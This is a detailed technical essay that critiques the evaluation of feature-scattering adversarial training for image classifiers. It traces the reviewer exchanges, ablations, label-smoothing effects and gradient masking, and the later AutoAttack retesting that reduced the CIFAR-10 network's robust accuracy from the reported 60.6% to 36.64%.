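Zhang and Wang take the CIFAR-100 result as further evidence that the relations between images matter. CIFAR-100 is an odd dataset to draw this from, because in their batches of 60 an image has on average only 0.6 others of its class to share weight with. The matching should therefore couple images least on this dataset, unless similar classes share a lot of weight. Matching each CIFAR-100 image only to itself would have tested their claim, but they ran that comparison only on CIFAR-10.

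### Warning signs in the white-box results

The network from ordinary adversarial training had about the same accuracy under PGD-100 as under a 100-step margin-loss attack (44.8% and 45.4%). The feature-scattering network's accuracy fell from 68.6% under PGD-100 to 60.6% under the margin-loss attack. At least 800 of the 10,000 test images must therefore have withstood PGD-100 but not the margin-loss attack, so the network's true robustness must be lower than 68.6%. On CIFAR-100, the feature-scattering network's accuracy differed by almost 16 points between the two attacks.

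This shows that a standard attack can fail badly on this network, though it doesn't prove that 60.6% was also too high. There was no particular reason to think the margin loss was the best loss to attack with.

One of Zhang and Wang's reviewers called the gap suspicious. In their reply, Zhang and Wang said that it shrank under stronger attacks, and they attributed the rest to their training method, which uses a one-step attack without labels. But the gap shrank only from 8.0 points at 100 steps to 7.6 at 1,000, and citing the training method doesn't explain why one attack misses images that the other breaks.

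The SVHN results have a different problem. Between 20 and 100 steps, accuracy fell from 62.9% to 52.0% under PGD and from 61.3% to 50.8% under the margin loss. With ordinary adversarial training, it fell by less than 2 points. In Zhang and Wang's released evaluation code, each step of the 20-step attack moves a pixel by 2, so a pixel can cross its whole permitted range, from −8 to +8, in eight steps. Distance therefore doesn't explain why accuracy keeps falling so much after 20 steps. More likely, the gradient keeps changing direction.

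At 100 steps on the margin loss, the lead over ordinary adversarial training was down to 3.5 points, about a third of what the previous 80 steps had taken away. Zhang and Wang ran longer attacks for the reviewers, but the results they gave were for CIFAR-10:

| Steps | 10 | 20 | 40 | 100 | 500 | 1,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PGD | 70.9 | 70.5 | 70.3 | 68.6 | 66.8 | 66.4 |
| Margin loss | 62.6 | 62.4 | 62.1 | 60.6 | 59.0 | 58.8 |

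The figures for 500 and 1,000 steps are the lowest of five runs. Carlini and colleagues suggest doubling the number of steps to check whether an attack has converged. An evaluator who went from 20 steps to 40 would have seen accuracy change by 0.2 or 0.3 points and might well have stopped, although further steps lower it by more than 3 points. Accuracy under these attacks seems to have levelled off by 1,000 steps.

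Zhang and Wang also plotted the cross-entropy loss during 20 runs of PGD from random starting points. The loss rose fairly steadily and soon levelled off, with little variation between runs. Mądry and colleagues had made much the same argument for their own network. The argument is weaker here, because the margin-loss attack had already broken hundreds of images that PGD could not. Another figure shows the loss surface around a single image, but only along the direction of an attack and one random direction, in a space of 3,072 dimensions.

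### Changing the perturbation and the matching

To find out where the improvement came from, Zhang and Wang swapped out parts of the method and kept the other settings the same. They perturbed the training images with random noise or with an attack that uses the true labels. They also replaced the transport matching with either a uniform one, in which every clean image is matched with equal weight to every perturbed image in the batch, or one that pairs each image only with its own perturbed version.

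| Variant | Clean | PGD-20 | PGD-100 | Margin, 20 steps | Margin, 100 steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random noise | 95.3 | 29.9 | 18.3 | 34.7 | 26.2 |
| Attack with labels | 86.9 | 56.0 | 54.5 | 51.2 | 50.3 |
| Uniform matching | 90.0 | 57.1 | 54.7 | 53.2 | 51.4 |
| Each image matched to itself | 87.4 | 57.5 | 56.0 | 52.4 | 50.6 |
| Transport matching (the full method) | 90.0 | 70.5 | 68.6 | 62.4 | 60.6 |

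Transport matching adds 10 points to the score under the strongest attack, compared with matching each image to itself. Coupling the images alone doesn't explain the gain, since uniform matching couples the whole batch and adds less than a point. Without transport matching, maximizing feature distance does no better than a label-based attack.

Training with that label-based attack is a useful comparison because it uses the same smoothing and longer schedule as feature scattering. The resulting network scored 50.3% under the strongest attack, while ordinary adversarial training scored 45.4%, so about 5 of the 15 points in the headline comparison appear without feature scattering. Another reviewer had asked about PGD training that doesn't use the true labels, and Zhang and Wang replied with results for a network trained on attacks towards randomly chosen classes. It scored 49.9% under PGD-100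 and 48.5% under the margin loss, which is also above ordinary adversarial training.

The most awkward row is for the network trained with random noise, which involves no attack. It scored 29.9% under PGD-20, while a normally trained network scores 0%. A little of that could be real robustness, but the score dropped to 18.3% after 100 steps, which means much of the 29.9% came from stopping the attack before it had finished.

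Carlini and colleagues recommend almost exactly this test, in which the evaluator removes the parts of a defence that are supposed to provide the security and attacks what remains. If the model still looks robust, the remaining parts are probably interfering with the attack. Here, those parts were the noise, the longer schedule and the label smoothing. The full method uses the same smoothing and schedule, so some of its measured robustness could also come from interference with the attack. Zhang and Wang treated the noise-trained network only as a baseline that their method had beaten, and concluded that feature scattering was the main reason for the improved robustness.

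### Label smoothing, batch size and the solver

The reviewer who found smoothing of 0.5 unusually strong told Zhang and Wang to analyse its effect or consider removing it, and another pointed out that 0.8 did better in their own supplement, at about 65% against the strongest attack. Zhang and Wang answered that they had set 0.5 without tuning it and had looked at other values only afterwards. They then gave results for both training methods at nine strengths, apparently under PGD-100:

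| Smoothing | Ordinary adversarial | Feature scattering |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 44.8 | 35.3 |
| 0.1 | 46.4 | 56.2 |
| 0.2 | 46.7 | 59.2 |
| 0.3 | 46.1 | 61.8 |
| 0.4 | 46.2 | 58.9 |
| 0.5 | 46.1 | 68.4 |
| 0.6 | 45.6 | 70.1 |
| 0.7 | 46.8 | 71.2 |
| 0.8 | 47.4 | 69.7 |

Without smoothing, feature scattering is 9.5 points worse than ordinary adversarial training. Smoothing of 0.1 improves feature scattering by 21 points, and smoothing of 0.5 by 33 points. Smoothing improves ordinary adversarial training by at most 2.6 points.

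With smoothing fixed at 0.5, replacing the label-based attack with feature scattering raises accuracy under PGD-100 by 14 points. Adding the smoothing to feature scattering raises it by more than twice as much. The benefit depends on combining the two, and the larger gain from smoothing undercuts the claim that feature scattering is the main contributor.

Zhang and Wang accept that their method needs smoothing. They reason that scattering spreads out the features, so the labels should be spread out too, much as in mixup, which trains on blends of two images with correspondingly blended labels. That may be right, but the table measures robustness with PGD, so the results would look the same if the smoothing mostly made the network harder for PGD to attack.

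Batch size also had a large effect. Under PGD-100, accuracy was 58.7% with batches of 40, 62.7% with 50 and 68.4% with 60, then stayed level up to 80. Zhang and Wang say that larger batches help the matching, which is plausible because the method relies on it. However, training with batches of 40 also updates the weights 1.5 times as often per pass through the data as training with batches of 60. They gave no figures for ordinary adversarial training at the same batch sizes.

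They also tried a second way to compute the matching, the inexact proximal point method, or IPOT. Under 100 steps on the margin loss, it scored 56.9% on CIFAR-10, 48.4% on SVHN and 29.3% on CIFAR-100, which is 3.7, 2.4 and 1.3 points below the Sinkhorn algorithm. Zhang and Wang call the two comparable. That seems reasonable, given how unevenly the scores move in the smoothing table, where they drop by 3 points between 0.3 and 0.4 and then jump by almost 10. Training the same network twice might produce differences as large as those between the solvers. (The function that the released training code calls has both "sinkhorn" and "IPOT" in its name.)

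### The black-box table

All three of Zhang and Wang's reviewers noticed something wrong with the black-box results. Zhang and Wang had made adversarial images on two substitute networks, an undefended one and a second network trained with feature scattering, and tested them on the original. The submitted paper gave these accuracies:

| Substitute network | PGD-20 | PGD-100 | Margin, 20 steps | Margin, 100 steps |
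| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Undefended | 89.0 | 67.8 | 62.1 | 59.7 |
| Feature scattering | 81.3 | 67.6 | 62.2 | 59.7 |

The margin-loss attack had left accuracy at 60.6% with full access to the network. According to this table, the same attack lowered accuracy slightly further when its images were made on an undefended substitute, which is a standard warning sign of gradient masking. The result was also implausible, because images made on undefended networks hardly affect adversarially trained ones. One reviewer noted that Mądry's network still scored 86% against such images.

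The explanation turned out to be mundane. Zhang and Wang replied that all but the PGD-20 column contained white-box results, which they had entered by mistake and noticed only after the submission deadline. The table itself supports this. Two very different substitutes should not produce nearly identical numbers in three columns out of four, and those numbers are within a point of the white-box ones. The corrected table was:

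| Substitute network | PGD-20 | PGD-100 | Margin, 20 steps | Margin, 100 steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Undefended | 89.0 | 88.7 | 88.9 | 88.8 |
| Feature scattering | 81.6 | 81.0 | 80.3 | 79.8 |

These black-box attacks are much weaker than the white-box ones, as they should be, so the strongest single piece of evidence for gradient masking is absent. This is only modest evidence against masking, though, because neither substitute model was well suited to detecting it. Attacks generated on the undefended substitute would barely have affected any adversarially trained network.

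If feature-scattering training masks gradients, it also masks them in the second feature-scattering network, which served as the substitute, so attacks on that substitute will produce weak adversarial images. When Mądry and colleagues tested their network against images made on an independently trained copy, accuracy fell from 87.3% to 64.2% under seven-step PGD, but only to 78.7% under the margin loss. The feature-scattering network lost 8 to 10 points under both. Its smaller drop under PGD means either that it was more robust to PGD images or that its copy produced weak ones.

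A network from ordinary adversarial training would have been a better substitute. Carlini and colleagues recommend such networks as a strong source of adversarial images that transfer to other models, and also suggest making images that fool several substitutes at once. Zhang and Wang already had an adversarially trained network among their baselines.

### Restarts and gradient-free attacks

The reviewers also wanted stronger attacks. One complained that Zhang and Wang had stopped at 100 steps, had not explained how many random restarts they used, and had not tried any attack that works without gradients. Zhang and Wang replied with the runs of 500 and 1,000 steps, each repeated five times from random starts. The five runs differed by at most 0.3 points, and they reported the lowest result.

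Another reviewer objected that this is the wrong way to count restarts. An attacker who gets five tries at an image needs only one to work, so the evaluator should count an image as broken if any run breaks it. Suppose one run on ten images breaks images 1 to 4, and another breaks images 3 to 6. Each run leaves an accuracy of 60%, so the worst run is also 60%. But together the two runs break six different images, so the correct figure is 40%.

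Counting image by image can lower the result but never raise it. The size of the drop here would depend on whether the five runs broke the same images, which can't be determined from the small spread between their totals. Carlini and colleagues also insist on counting this way, but they say the worst single attack often comes very close in practice, so the correction may have been small. The same rule applies across different attacks, so Zhang and Wang could also have combined PGD with the margin loss.

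The gradient-free attack was less convincing. Such attacks query the network and use only its outputs, so they can expose gradient masking by succeeding where PGD fails. Zhang and Wang used a greedy local search, which lowered accuracy from 90.0% on clean images to 89.9%, and said that this further confirmed the absence of masking. The search had succeeded on roughly one image in a thousand, while PGD had succeeded on more than 200 in a thousand. It missed nearly all the adversarial images already known to exist, so it could not be relied on to find others.

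The reviewer who had asked for the test also told Zhang and Wang that the attack seemed weak, and suggested others. One candidate was SPSA, which estimates the gradient from how the loss changes between randomly chosen nearby images. Carlini and colleagues note that it has broken many defences, though its settings can be hard to tune. Zhang and Wang could also have run their greedy search on the undefended network to see whether it worked there.

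### What a defender's own tests can establish

Zhang and Wang's attack with 1,000 steps on the margin loss left 58.8% of the test images correctly classified. The network therefore misclassifies at least 41.2% of them, either unaltered or after a change within the pixel limit, and no later test can lower that figure. The remaining 58.8% are images on which a particular set of attacks failed, so stronger attacks might still succeed on some of them.

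Ablations leave the same uncertainty. They show which parts of a method raise its score under an attack, but a part that only obstructs the attack also raises the score. Testing more parts or datasets doesn't help if the attack stays the same.

Carlini and colleagues argue that defenders should design attacks against their own defence, starting by asking why existing attacks might fail on it. Researchers developed the standard attacks on older defences, so those attacks may work poorly on a new one. Zhang and Wang varied the number of steps, the starting points and the loss, but none of their reported attacks was designed around feature scattering or label smoothing. The 8-point gap between the losses was a good starting point for designing one. Zhang and Wang could simply have attacked towards each of the nine wrong classes in turn, which Carlini and colleagues say can work better than a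 single attack on the true class.

It is hard for anyone to attack their own defence well. Attacks often fail because the researcher made a fixable mistake in applying them, and a defender who has spent months on a method has little reason to look for the mistake when the result is good. Carlini and colleagues think that outside researchers should re-evaluate defences even when the original tests followed all of Carlini and colleagues' advice. They estimated in 2019 that only one paper re-evaluated defences for every ten that proposed one.

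One reviewer raised the score for Zhang and Wang's paper from 5 to 7, mainly because of the corrected black-box table, but was uneasy that nobody had caught the error before submission. This reviewer also gave much weight to the promise to release the code, which would let others check the claims. A second reviewer moved to acceptance but still asked for better gradient-free attacks. The third urged the authors to share the trained model before the conference and offered to test it privately.

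The decision to accept Zhang and Wang's paper came with recommendations to release the code and models, correct the black-box results, count the restarts properly, and add gradient-free attacks and ablations. The reviewers had also agreed that the paper's theorem about its coupled regularizer was meaningless and should be removed. The paper never defined "coupled", and adding a tiny coupled term to any regularizer would make it count as coupled without changing how the method behaves.

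Zhang and Wang released the code. On their project page, they argue that the black-box and white-box results together show "model improvement instead of gradient masking", although AutoAttack later reduced the network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 36.64%.

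## Retesting with AutoAttack and other general attacks

Zhang and Wang published their trained CIFAR-10 network along with the code, so other researchers could attack it. In 2020, Croce and Hein included it in a test of more than 50 models from 35 papers. Its accuracy under AutoAttack, their set of attacks, was 24 percentage points lower than Zhang and Wang had reported.

AutoAttack combines four attacks. Two are versions of a modified PGD attack that use different losses. The third, FAB, is a minimum-norm attack, which searches for the smallest change that alters the prediction, and the fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients. An image counts as broken if any of the four succeeds on it. AutoAttack runs with the same settings on every model, so defenders can't weaken it by choosing bad settings, but nobody strengthens it for a particular defence either. Croce and Hein recommend it as a minimum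 test for new defences and don't claim it is the strongest possible attack.

Using a mixture of attacks matters because an attack that works well on most networks can fail completely on one. One defence in the test produces scores that jump abruptly as the image changes, which makes its gradients nearly useless. FAB caused no errors on the images that this network had classified correctly, but Square Attack cut the network's accuracy from 79.28% to 20.44%.

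### How Auto-PGD chooses its step size

PGD usually moves each pixel by the same distance at every step. Croce and Hein found that the loss then levels off after a few steps, unless the steps are extremely small, and that extremely small steps don't lead to better results in the end. A large number of steps is therefore poor evidence that an attack is strong. Their version, Auto-PGD, starts with large steps and shortens them when progress stalls. Each update combines a gradient step with part of the previous move:

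$$z = \Pi\big(x^t + \eta\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x^t))\big)$$

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + 0.75\,(z - x^t) + 0.25\,(x^t - x^{t-1})\big)$$

The step size η starts at twice the pixel limit, which is enough to carry a pixel from one end of its permitted range to the other. In a run of 100 steps, the attack checks its progress after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It halves η if either of these holds:

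- Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last check raised the loss.
- The last check left η unchanged, and the highest loss found so far has not improved since then.

The condition on the highest loss detects cycles. An attack that raises the loss on three steps and undoes the whole gain on the fourth would pass the 75% test without making progress. After each halving of the step size, the attack restarts from the image with the highest loss so far. The long first stretch explores the permitted range, and the shorter ones refine the best image found. The user chooses only the number of steps.

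Croce and Hein compared Auto-PGD with six fixed-step versions of PGD on 43 models. Auto-PGD beat the best of the six on 32 models when the attacks used cross-entropy and on 37 when they used the margin loss.

### The ratio loss

Cross-entropy and the margin loss both depend on the scale of the scores. Croce and Hein's difference-of-logits-ratio loss removes this dependence by dividing the margin by another difference between scores:

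$$\text{ratio loss} = -\frac{z_y - \max_{i \ne y} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}$$

Here z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the highest and third-highest scores. For a correctly classified image, the loss lies between −1 and 0. It rises as the second-highest score approaches the highest while the third-highest does not, and it becomes positive once a wrong class has the highest score.

The earlier image, with scores of 2.0 for cat, 1.8 for dog and 1.0 for frog, has a ratio loss of −0.2/1.0, or −0.2. Multiplying all three scores by 100 would reduce the cross-entropy from 0.78 to about 2 × 10⁻⁹, leaving an attack with almost no gradient. The margin loss would change from −0.2 to −20, but the ratio loss would stay at −0.2.

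Label smoothing of 0.5 trains the feature-scattering network to keep the gap between the scores of the right and wrong classes close to 2.4, so extreme scores are unlikely to be its main problem. The ratio loss should therefore have only a modest advantage over the margin loss here.

### Why the attack aims at nine classes

An untargeted attack on the ratio loss tries to raise the score of whichever wrong class currently scores highest, which may be a class it can't raise far enough. Suppose cat scores 3.0, dog 2.0 and frog 1.5. No change within the pixel limit can raise dog above 2.9, but some changes would raise frog to 3.2 and make the network misclassify the image. If the changes that raise dog also hold frog down, the untargeted attack will keep trying to raise dog and fail. An attack that targets frog from the start can succeed.

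AutoAttack therefore runs Auto-PGD separately towards each of nine wrong classes, using a targeted version of the loss in which t is the target class:

$$\text{targeted ratio loss} = -\frac{z_y - z_t}{z_{(1)} - \tfrac12\big(z_{(3)} + z_{(4)}\big)}$$

The denominator has to change because the target might be the third-ranked class. The original denominator would then equal the numerator, and the loss would stay at −1 however the attack changed the image.

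The nine targets are the wrong classes with the highest scores on the clean image. They cover every wrong class on CIFAR-10 but only the most likely ones on a dataset with 1,000 classes. The amount of computation is the same in both cases.

### Square Attack's random search

Square Attack uses only the network's output scores. It picks a square at a random position in the image and shifts the colours inside it by as much as the pixel limit allows. It keeps the change if the new scores are closer to a misclassification and discards it otherwise, then tries another square. The squares start at 80% of the image and shrink during the search. AutoAttack allows 5,000 tries per image.

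On an ordinary network, such a search has less information than a gradient attack and usually breaks fewer images.

### The results on the feature-scattering network

Croce and Hein ran each attack on all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images with a perturbation limit of 8/255. They also tested the untargeted ratio loss, which isn't part of AutoAttack. The table gives accuracy in per cent for the feature-scattering network and for Mądry and colleagues' released network, which was trained with ordinary adversarial training.

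| Attack | Feature scattering | Mądry and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 89.98 | 87.14 |
| Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | 64.42 | 44.75 |
| Auto-PGD, untargeted ratio loss | 48.96 | 46.03 |
| Auto-PGD, nine targets | 37.29 | 44.28 |
| FAB, nine targets | 38.48 | 44.75 |
| Square Attack | 59.12 | 53.10 |
| AutoAttack (all except the untargeted ratio loss) | 36.64 | 44.04 |
| Previously reported | 60.6 | 47.04 |

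The gradient attacks gave results within 2 points of each other on Mądry and colleagues' network, but up to 27 points apart on the feature-scattering network. An evaluator's choice of attack could therefore make feature scattering look far better or somewhat worse than ordinary adversarial training.

Part of the gap between cross-entropy and the untargeted ratio loss arises because the ratio-loss attack had five random restarts and the cross-entropy attack had none. With five restarts, Auto-PGD on cross-entropy left accuracy at 62.03%, still 13 points higher than with the ratio loss. Most of the difference comes from comparing the true class with only one other class. The margin loss also does this, and Auto-PGD on that loss left accuracy at about 52%. Allowing for the scale of the scores lowered accuracy by only another 2 or 3 points.

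Switching from the untargeted to the targeted ratio loss lowered accuracy by a further 11.67 points, so for at least 1,167 images the untargeted attack missed an adversarial image within the limit. The same switch lowered accuracy by 1.75 points on Mądry and colleagues' network, and by less than 4 points on 17 of the 24 CIFAR-10 models that Croce and Hein compared in this way.

The targeted attack's nine runs take a total of 900 steps, fewer than one of Zhang and Wang's 1,000-step runs on the margin loss, which left accuracy at 58.8%. Trying each wrong class in turn, as Carlini and colleagues had suggested in 2019, was far more useful than adding steps.

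FAB came within 1.2 points of the targeted attack, although the two optimize different objectives. The targeted attack alone would have been enough to overturn the original claim, and adding FAB, Square Attack and the cross-entropy attack caused only 65 more images to be misclassified.

Square Attack's result is the clearest sign that the network's gradients may be misleading. This random search, which doesn't use the network's weights, reduced accuracy to 59.12%, while the strongest white-box attack in Zhang and Wang's paper reduced it to 60.6%. The longer runs they gave the reviewers did very slightly better than Square Attack, at 58.8%. Square Attack also beat Auto-PGD on cross-entropy by more than 5 points, although it was 8 points weaker than Auto-PGD on Mądry and colleagues' network. It broke more than 3,000 images, whereas Zhang and Wang's own gradient-free search broke about ten,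 a failure they had taken as further evidence against gradient masking.

### Large steps and restarts

Croce and Hein's appendix contains another sign of trouble. They attacked each network using PGD with fixed steps, 100 of them with five restarts. On the 0 to 255 scale, the results for the feature-scattering network were:

| Loss | Steps of 0.8 | Steps of 2 | Steps of 16 | Auto-PGD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
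| Cross-entropy | 67.4 | 66.8 | 57.3 | 62.0 |
| Margin | 56.0 | 55.3 | 48.6 | 51.6 |
| Ratio | 55.7 | 54.7 | 46.6 | 49.0 |

With a limit of 8, a step of 16 moves every pixel that has a nonzero gradient to one end of its permitted range, so the attack jumps between extreme images instead of climbing gradually. Croce and Hein compare it to a random search with some guidance from the gradient. Steps of 16 did 1.6 to 1.8 points worse than steps of 2 on Mądry and colleagues' network, but 7 to 9 points better on the feature-scattering network, where they also beat Auto-PGD. Croce and Hein think that defences with this pattern have probably reshaped the loss so that ordinary gradient attacks can't climb it properly.

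The table also helps settle the reviewers' argument about restarts. With a step size of 2, as in Zhang and Wang's 20-step evaluation code, 100 steps on the margin loss reduced accuracy to 55.3%. Zhang and Wang reported 60.6% for 100 steps, and 58.8% for the best of five runs with 1,000 steps. Croce and Hein's figure is most likely lower because they counted an image as broken if any of the five runs broke it. Zhang and Wang's runs had almost identical totals, but such runs evidently break different images. Correct counting would have lowered the defence's accuracy by several points even without a new attack.

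### Defences that lost as much

Under AutoAttack, robust accuracy was within 6 points of the published figure for 16 of the 25 CIFAR-10 models tested at 8/255. The other nine fell more than 11 points below their published figures, and several of them resemble feature scattering.

| Training | Clean | Reported | AutoAttack | Loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary adversarial (Mądry and colleagues) | 87.14 | 47.04 | 44.04 | 3.00 |
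| Feature scattering | 89.98 | 60.6 | 36.64 | 23.96 |
| Adversarial interpolation | 90.25 | 68.7 | 36.45 | 32.25 |
| Sensible adversarial learning | 91.51 | 57.23 | 34.22 | 23.01 |
| Bilateral adversarial, R-MOSA-LA-4 | 92.80 | 58.6 | 29.35 | 29.25 |
| Bilateral adversarial, R-MC-LA-4 | 92.82 | 66.9 | 26.93 | 39.97 |

Zhang helped develop both adversarial interpolation and bilateral training. The five networks that lost heavily had all been reported as more robust than networks trained with ordinary adversarial training, but were less robust when retested. Feature scattering did improve on bilateral training by 7 to 10 points, so part of the progress that Zhang and Wang reported over their earlier work was real.

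The networks also had unusually high clean accuracy. Of the 25 CIFAR-10 models, seven classified more than 89.9% of clean images correctly, and all seven lost at least 15 points under AutoAttack. At the time, a defence that appeared to gain robustness with little loss of clean accuracy deserved extra suspicion.

Comparing Square Attack with Auto-PGD using the cross-entropy loss would have flagged some of these defences without any knowledge of how they worked. Square Attack was stronger against five of the 25 models, including feature scattering, adversarial interpolation and one of the bilateral networks. All five lost more than 11 points. But it was not stronger against sensible adversarial learning or the other bilateral network, so passing this comparison would have been weak evidence that a defence was robust.

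### In what sense the defence is broken

In Croce and Hein's test, the network trained with feature scattering still classified 3,664 of the 10,000 test images correctly under all four attacks. The robust accuracy of some other defences fell to almost zero. A normally trained network has a robust accuracy of zero at the same limit, so feature scattering does make a network harder to fool.

However, feature scattering no longer has an advantage over ordinary adversarial training. It led by 15 points in Zhang and Wang's tests but now trails Mądry and colleagues' network by 7.4. That network is deeper, so the comparison isn't perfectly matched, but allowing for the extra depth would hardly restore the claimed lead. Feature scattering is still 2.8 points more accurate on unaltered images, so someone who cares mostly about those might prefer it.

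Feature scattering saves compute by taking a single attack step during training, but fast adversarial training does too, which weakens this argument for the method. Croce and Hein also tested a network trained with fast adversarial training. That network kept 43.21% accuracy under AutoAttack with a much smaller architecture, although its clean accuracy was only 83.34%.

Croce and Hein tested only the complete method, not Zhang and Wang's variants, so their result doesn't show whether transport matching still beats matching each image to itself. Zhang and Wang measured a 10-point benefit, but their attack missed roughly 2,400 breakable images on the full method alone. The benefit could shrink, disappear or survive under a better attack.

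### A later attack on the same network

*Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack* (2022) reached almost the same figure with a different method. Its attack chooses starting directions to suit the network rather than at random. It also drops images that look too hard to break and uses the saved computation on the rest.

Ordinary iterated FGSM reduced the feature-scattering network's accuracy to 55.00%. Better starting directions lowered it to 38.24%, and also dropping the hard images from the attack lowered it to 36.70%. The two changes together lowered accuracy by only 0.7 to 1.3 points on the three other defences compared. The starting direction matters far more for feature scattering, which fits the earlier evidence that gradient attacks on this network get stuck.

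The paper added the same two changes to four different attacks, and each attack reduced the network's accuracy to between 36.70% and 36.75%. RobustBench, a public leaderboard that ranks models by AutoAttack and corrects the score when a stronger attack is known, still listed 36.64% as the network's lowest known accuracy in April 2026. This agreement suggests that AutoAttack's estimate is close to the network's true accuracy under attack. The estimate is still an upper bound on that accuracy, and most of the attacks used to obtain it follow gradients, so they could all miss the same adversarial examples.

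### SVHN and CIFAR-100

Croce and Hein's result applies only to the CIFAR-10 network. They didn't use SVHN, and their two CIFAR-100 models, which had 28.42% and 18.95% accuracy under AutoAttack, were trained with other defences.

Zhang and Wang's own results give little reason to expect the other networks to hold up better. The gap between accuracy under PGD-100 and under the margin-loss attack was about twice as large on CIFAR-100 as on CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-100 accuracy under PGD-100, 46.2%, also looks too high by later standards. The best CIFAR-100 model on RobustBench, trained with 50 million synthetic images, has a robust accuracy of 42.66%.

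On SVHN, a drop far smaller than the one on CIFAR-10 would be enough to reverse the 3.5-point lead that remained after 100 steps.

### Robust accuracy in 2026

The highest robust accuracy on RobustBench for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 is 73.71%, twice that of feature scattering. The network that achieved it also classifies 93.68% of clean images correctly. It is a very large wide residual network, WRN-94-16, trained on 300 million synthetic images in addition to CIFAR-10. It ranked first on the leaderboard in April 2026, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still listed it first in June. Feature scattering ranked 88th of 99 entries, and Mądry and colleagues' network ranked 79th.

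Model size and training data explain some of that gap. The best entry with WRN-28-10, the architecture Zhang and Wang used, reaches 67.73%, but it too used synthetic images (20 million). The best score among entries without extra or synthetic training images is 58.09%, so Zhang and Wang's original 60.6% would still lead that group seven years later if it had been correct.

The best current networks also have higher clean accuracy than networks trained with feature scattering. High clean accuracy combined with high robustness was a bad sign in 2020 models, but it is no longer one by itself.

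Habibi, Ziu and colleagues (2026), in *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*, trained a network without adversarial images and measured 76.63% at the same limit, which is nominally higher than the leaderboard's best. The network's internal units behave like coupled oscillators and start from random states, so the same image can produce different scores each time. Habibi and colleagues used the version of AutoAttack for randomised networks and say their figure isn't directly comparable with the leaderboard.

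That version averages the gradient over 20 passes through the network to cancel the randomness. According to Croce and Hein, it also leaves out FAB and uses untargeted losses, because cross-entropy worked best on the randomised defences they tested. On the feature-scattering network, the untargeted ratio loss alone would have overstated robust accuracy by 12 points. Nothing suggests that the oscillator network has the same weakness, but an untargeted test would be less likely to find it. Habibi and colleagues also ran Square Attack and attacks generated on another network, which provide some independent checks.

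### AutoAttack as a standard

AutoAttack can be fooled as well. RobustBench records several cases in which an attack designed for one model did better:

| Defence | AutoAttack | Lowest known accuracy | What lowered it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MeanSparse on WRN-94-16 | 75.28 | 73.10 | Auto-PGD with substitute gradients |
| Stable neural ODE | 71.28 | 64.20 | AutoAttack plus images made on the network it was built from |
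| k-winners-take-all | 18.50 | 7.40 | Auto-PGD plus 30 restarts of Square Attack |

MeanSparse would rank first on the leaderboard if the ranking used only AutoAttack results. It adds an operation that suppresses small variations in a trained network's features, and the attack adapted to it replaces that operation with a smoother one when computing gradients. The k-winners-take-all network's scores jump abruptly, and just running Square Attack for longer more than halved its accuracy.

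Researchers have also questioned AutoAttack as a standard, at least since *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021). In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) object that AutoAttack measures robustness at only one limit on pixel changes, although two models can swap ranks at another. When they varied the limit for ten ImageNet models, every model moved by at least two places in the ranking. They also point out that AutoAttack does not estimate how far its result is from the worst case.

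Their alternative combines minimum-norm attacks. These attacks search for the smallest successful change to each image, so a single run gives the robust accuracy at every perturbation limit. They chose the combination by measuring how much each attack and each additional restart contributed on 17 models, then tested it on 13 others. They scored every method against the best result any attack in their pool had found for each image, with 100 as a perfect match across all limits.

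For changes bounded by a pixel limit, the new combination matched or beat AutoAttack on ten of the 13 models. However, AutoAttack scored at least 98.29 on every one of these models, and the largest improvement was less than one point. Scionis and colleagues therefore make a better case for testing at several limits than for distrusting AutoAttack's result at the usual limit.

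## Why the first attacks failed: label smoothing and misleading gradients

The CIFAR-10 network trained with feature scattering had an accuracy of 68.6% under 100 steps of PGD, but 36.64% under AutoAttack. PGD therefore missed an adversarial example within the pixel limit for roughly 3,200 of the 10,000 test images. The main suspected cause is label smoothing, which Zhang and Wang used in training with a strength of 0.5. Several groups have since shown that smoothing can stop PGD from finding adversarial examples without removing them.

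### When one half of the margin loss drowns out the other

The margin loss is the highest wrong-class score minus the true class's score, so an attack can raise it by raising the first or lowering the second. Its gradient is the sum of the gradients of these two terms. Ma, Jiang and colleagues note in *Imbalanced Gradients* that the two gradients can point in opposite directions. If one is much larger, the attack follows it, even when the other leads to an adversarial example.

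They illustrate this with a classifier that has a single input x, which starts at 0 and can move by up to 2 either way. The numbers below are invented but follow the same pattern as the curves in their drawing.

| x | True class | Wrong class | Margin loss | Prediction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −2 | 2.3 | 2.6 | +0.3 | wrong |
| 0 | 2.0 | 1.0 | −1.0 | right |
| +2 | 1.2 | 0.8 | −0.4 | right |

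Suppose that at x = 0 the true class's score has a slope of −0.5 and the wrong class's score has a slope of −0.2. The margin loss then has a slope of −0.2 + 0.5 = +0.3, so the attack moves right. It ends at +2 with a higher loss but the same prediction. An attack that raised only the wrong class's score would have moved left and succeeded.

A real image has thousands of inputs, and the two terms may conflict on some and agree on others. Ma and colleagues measure the conflict with an imbalance ratio. They take only the inputs where the two gradients have opposite signs and divide them into those where the wrong-class term is steeper (set A) and those where the true-class term is steeper (set B). For each set they add up the absolute values of the margin loss's gradient:

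$$r_A = \sum_{i \in A} \left|\frac{\partial (z_{\max} - z_y)}{\partial x_i}\right|, \qquad r_B = \sum_{i \in B} \left|\frac{\partial (z_{\max} - z_y)}{\partial x_i}\right|, \qquad \text{ratio} = \max\left(\frac{r_A}{r_B}, \frac{r_B}{r_A}\right)$$

Here z_max is the highest wrong-class score. For example, three inputs might have gradients of −1, −1 and +2 for the wrong-class term and +4, +3 and −1 for the true-class term. The first two inputs belong to set B and contribute 3 and 2. The third belongs to set A and contributes 1, so the ratio of set B's total to set A's is 5.

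The average ratio over 1,000 test images was much higher for the feature-scattering network than for one trained with ordinary adversarial training. But the ratio is a poor guide to how much an attack has overestimated robustness. The defence MART had a higher ratio than sensible adversarial learning but was 11 points more robust.

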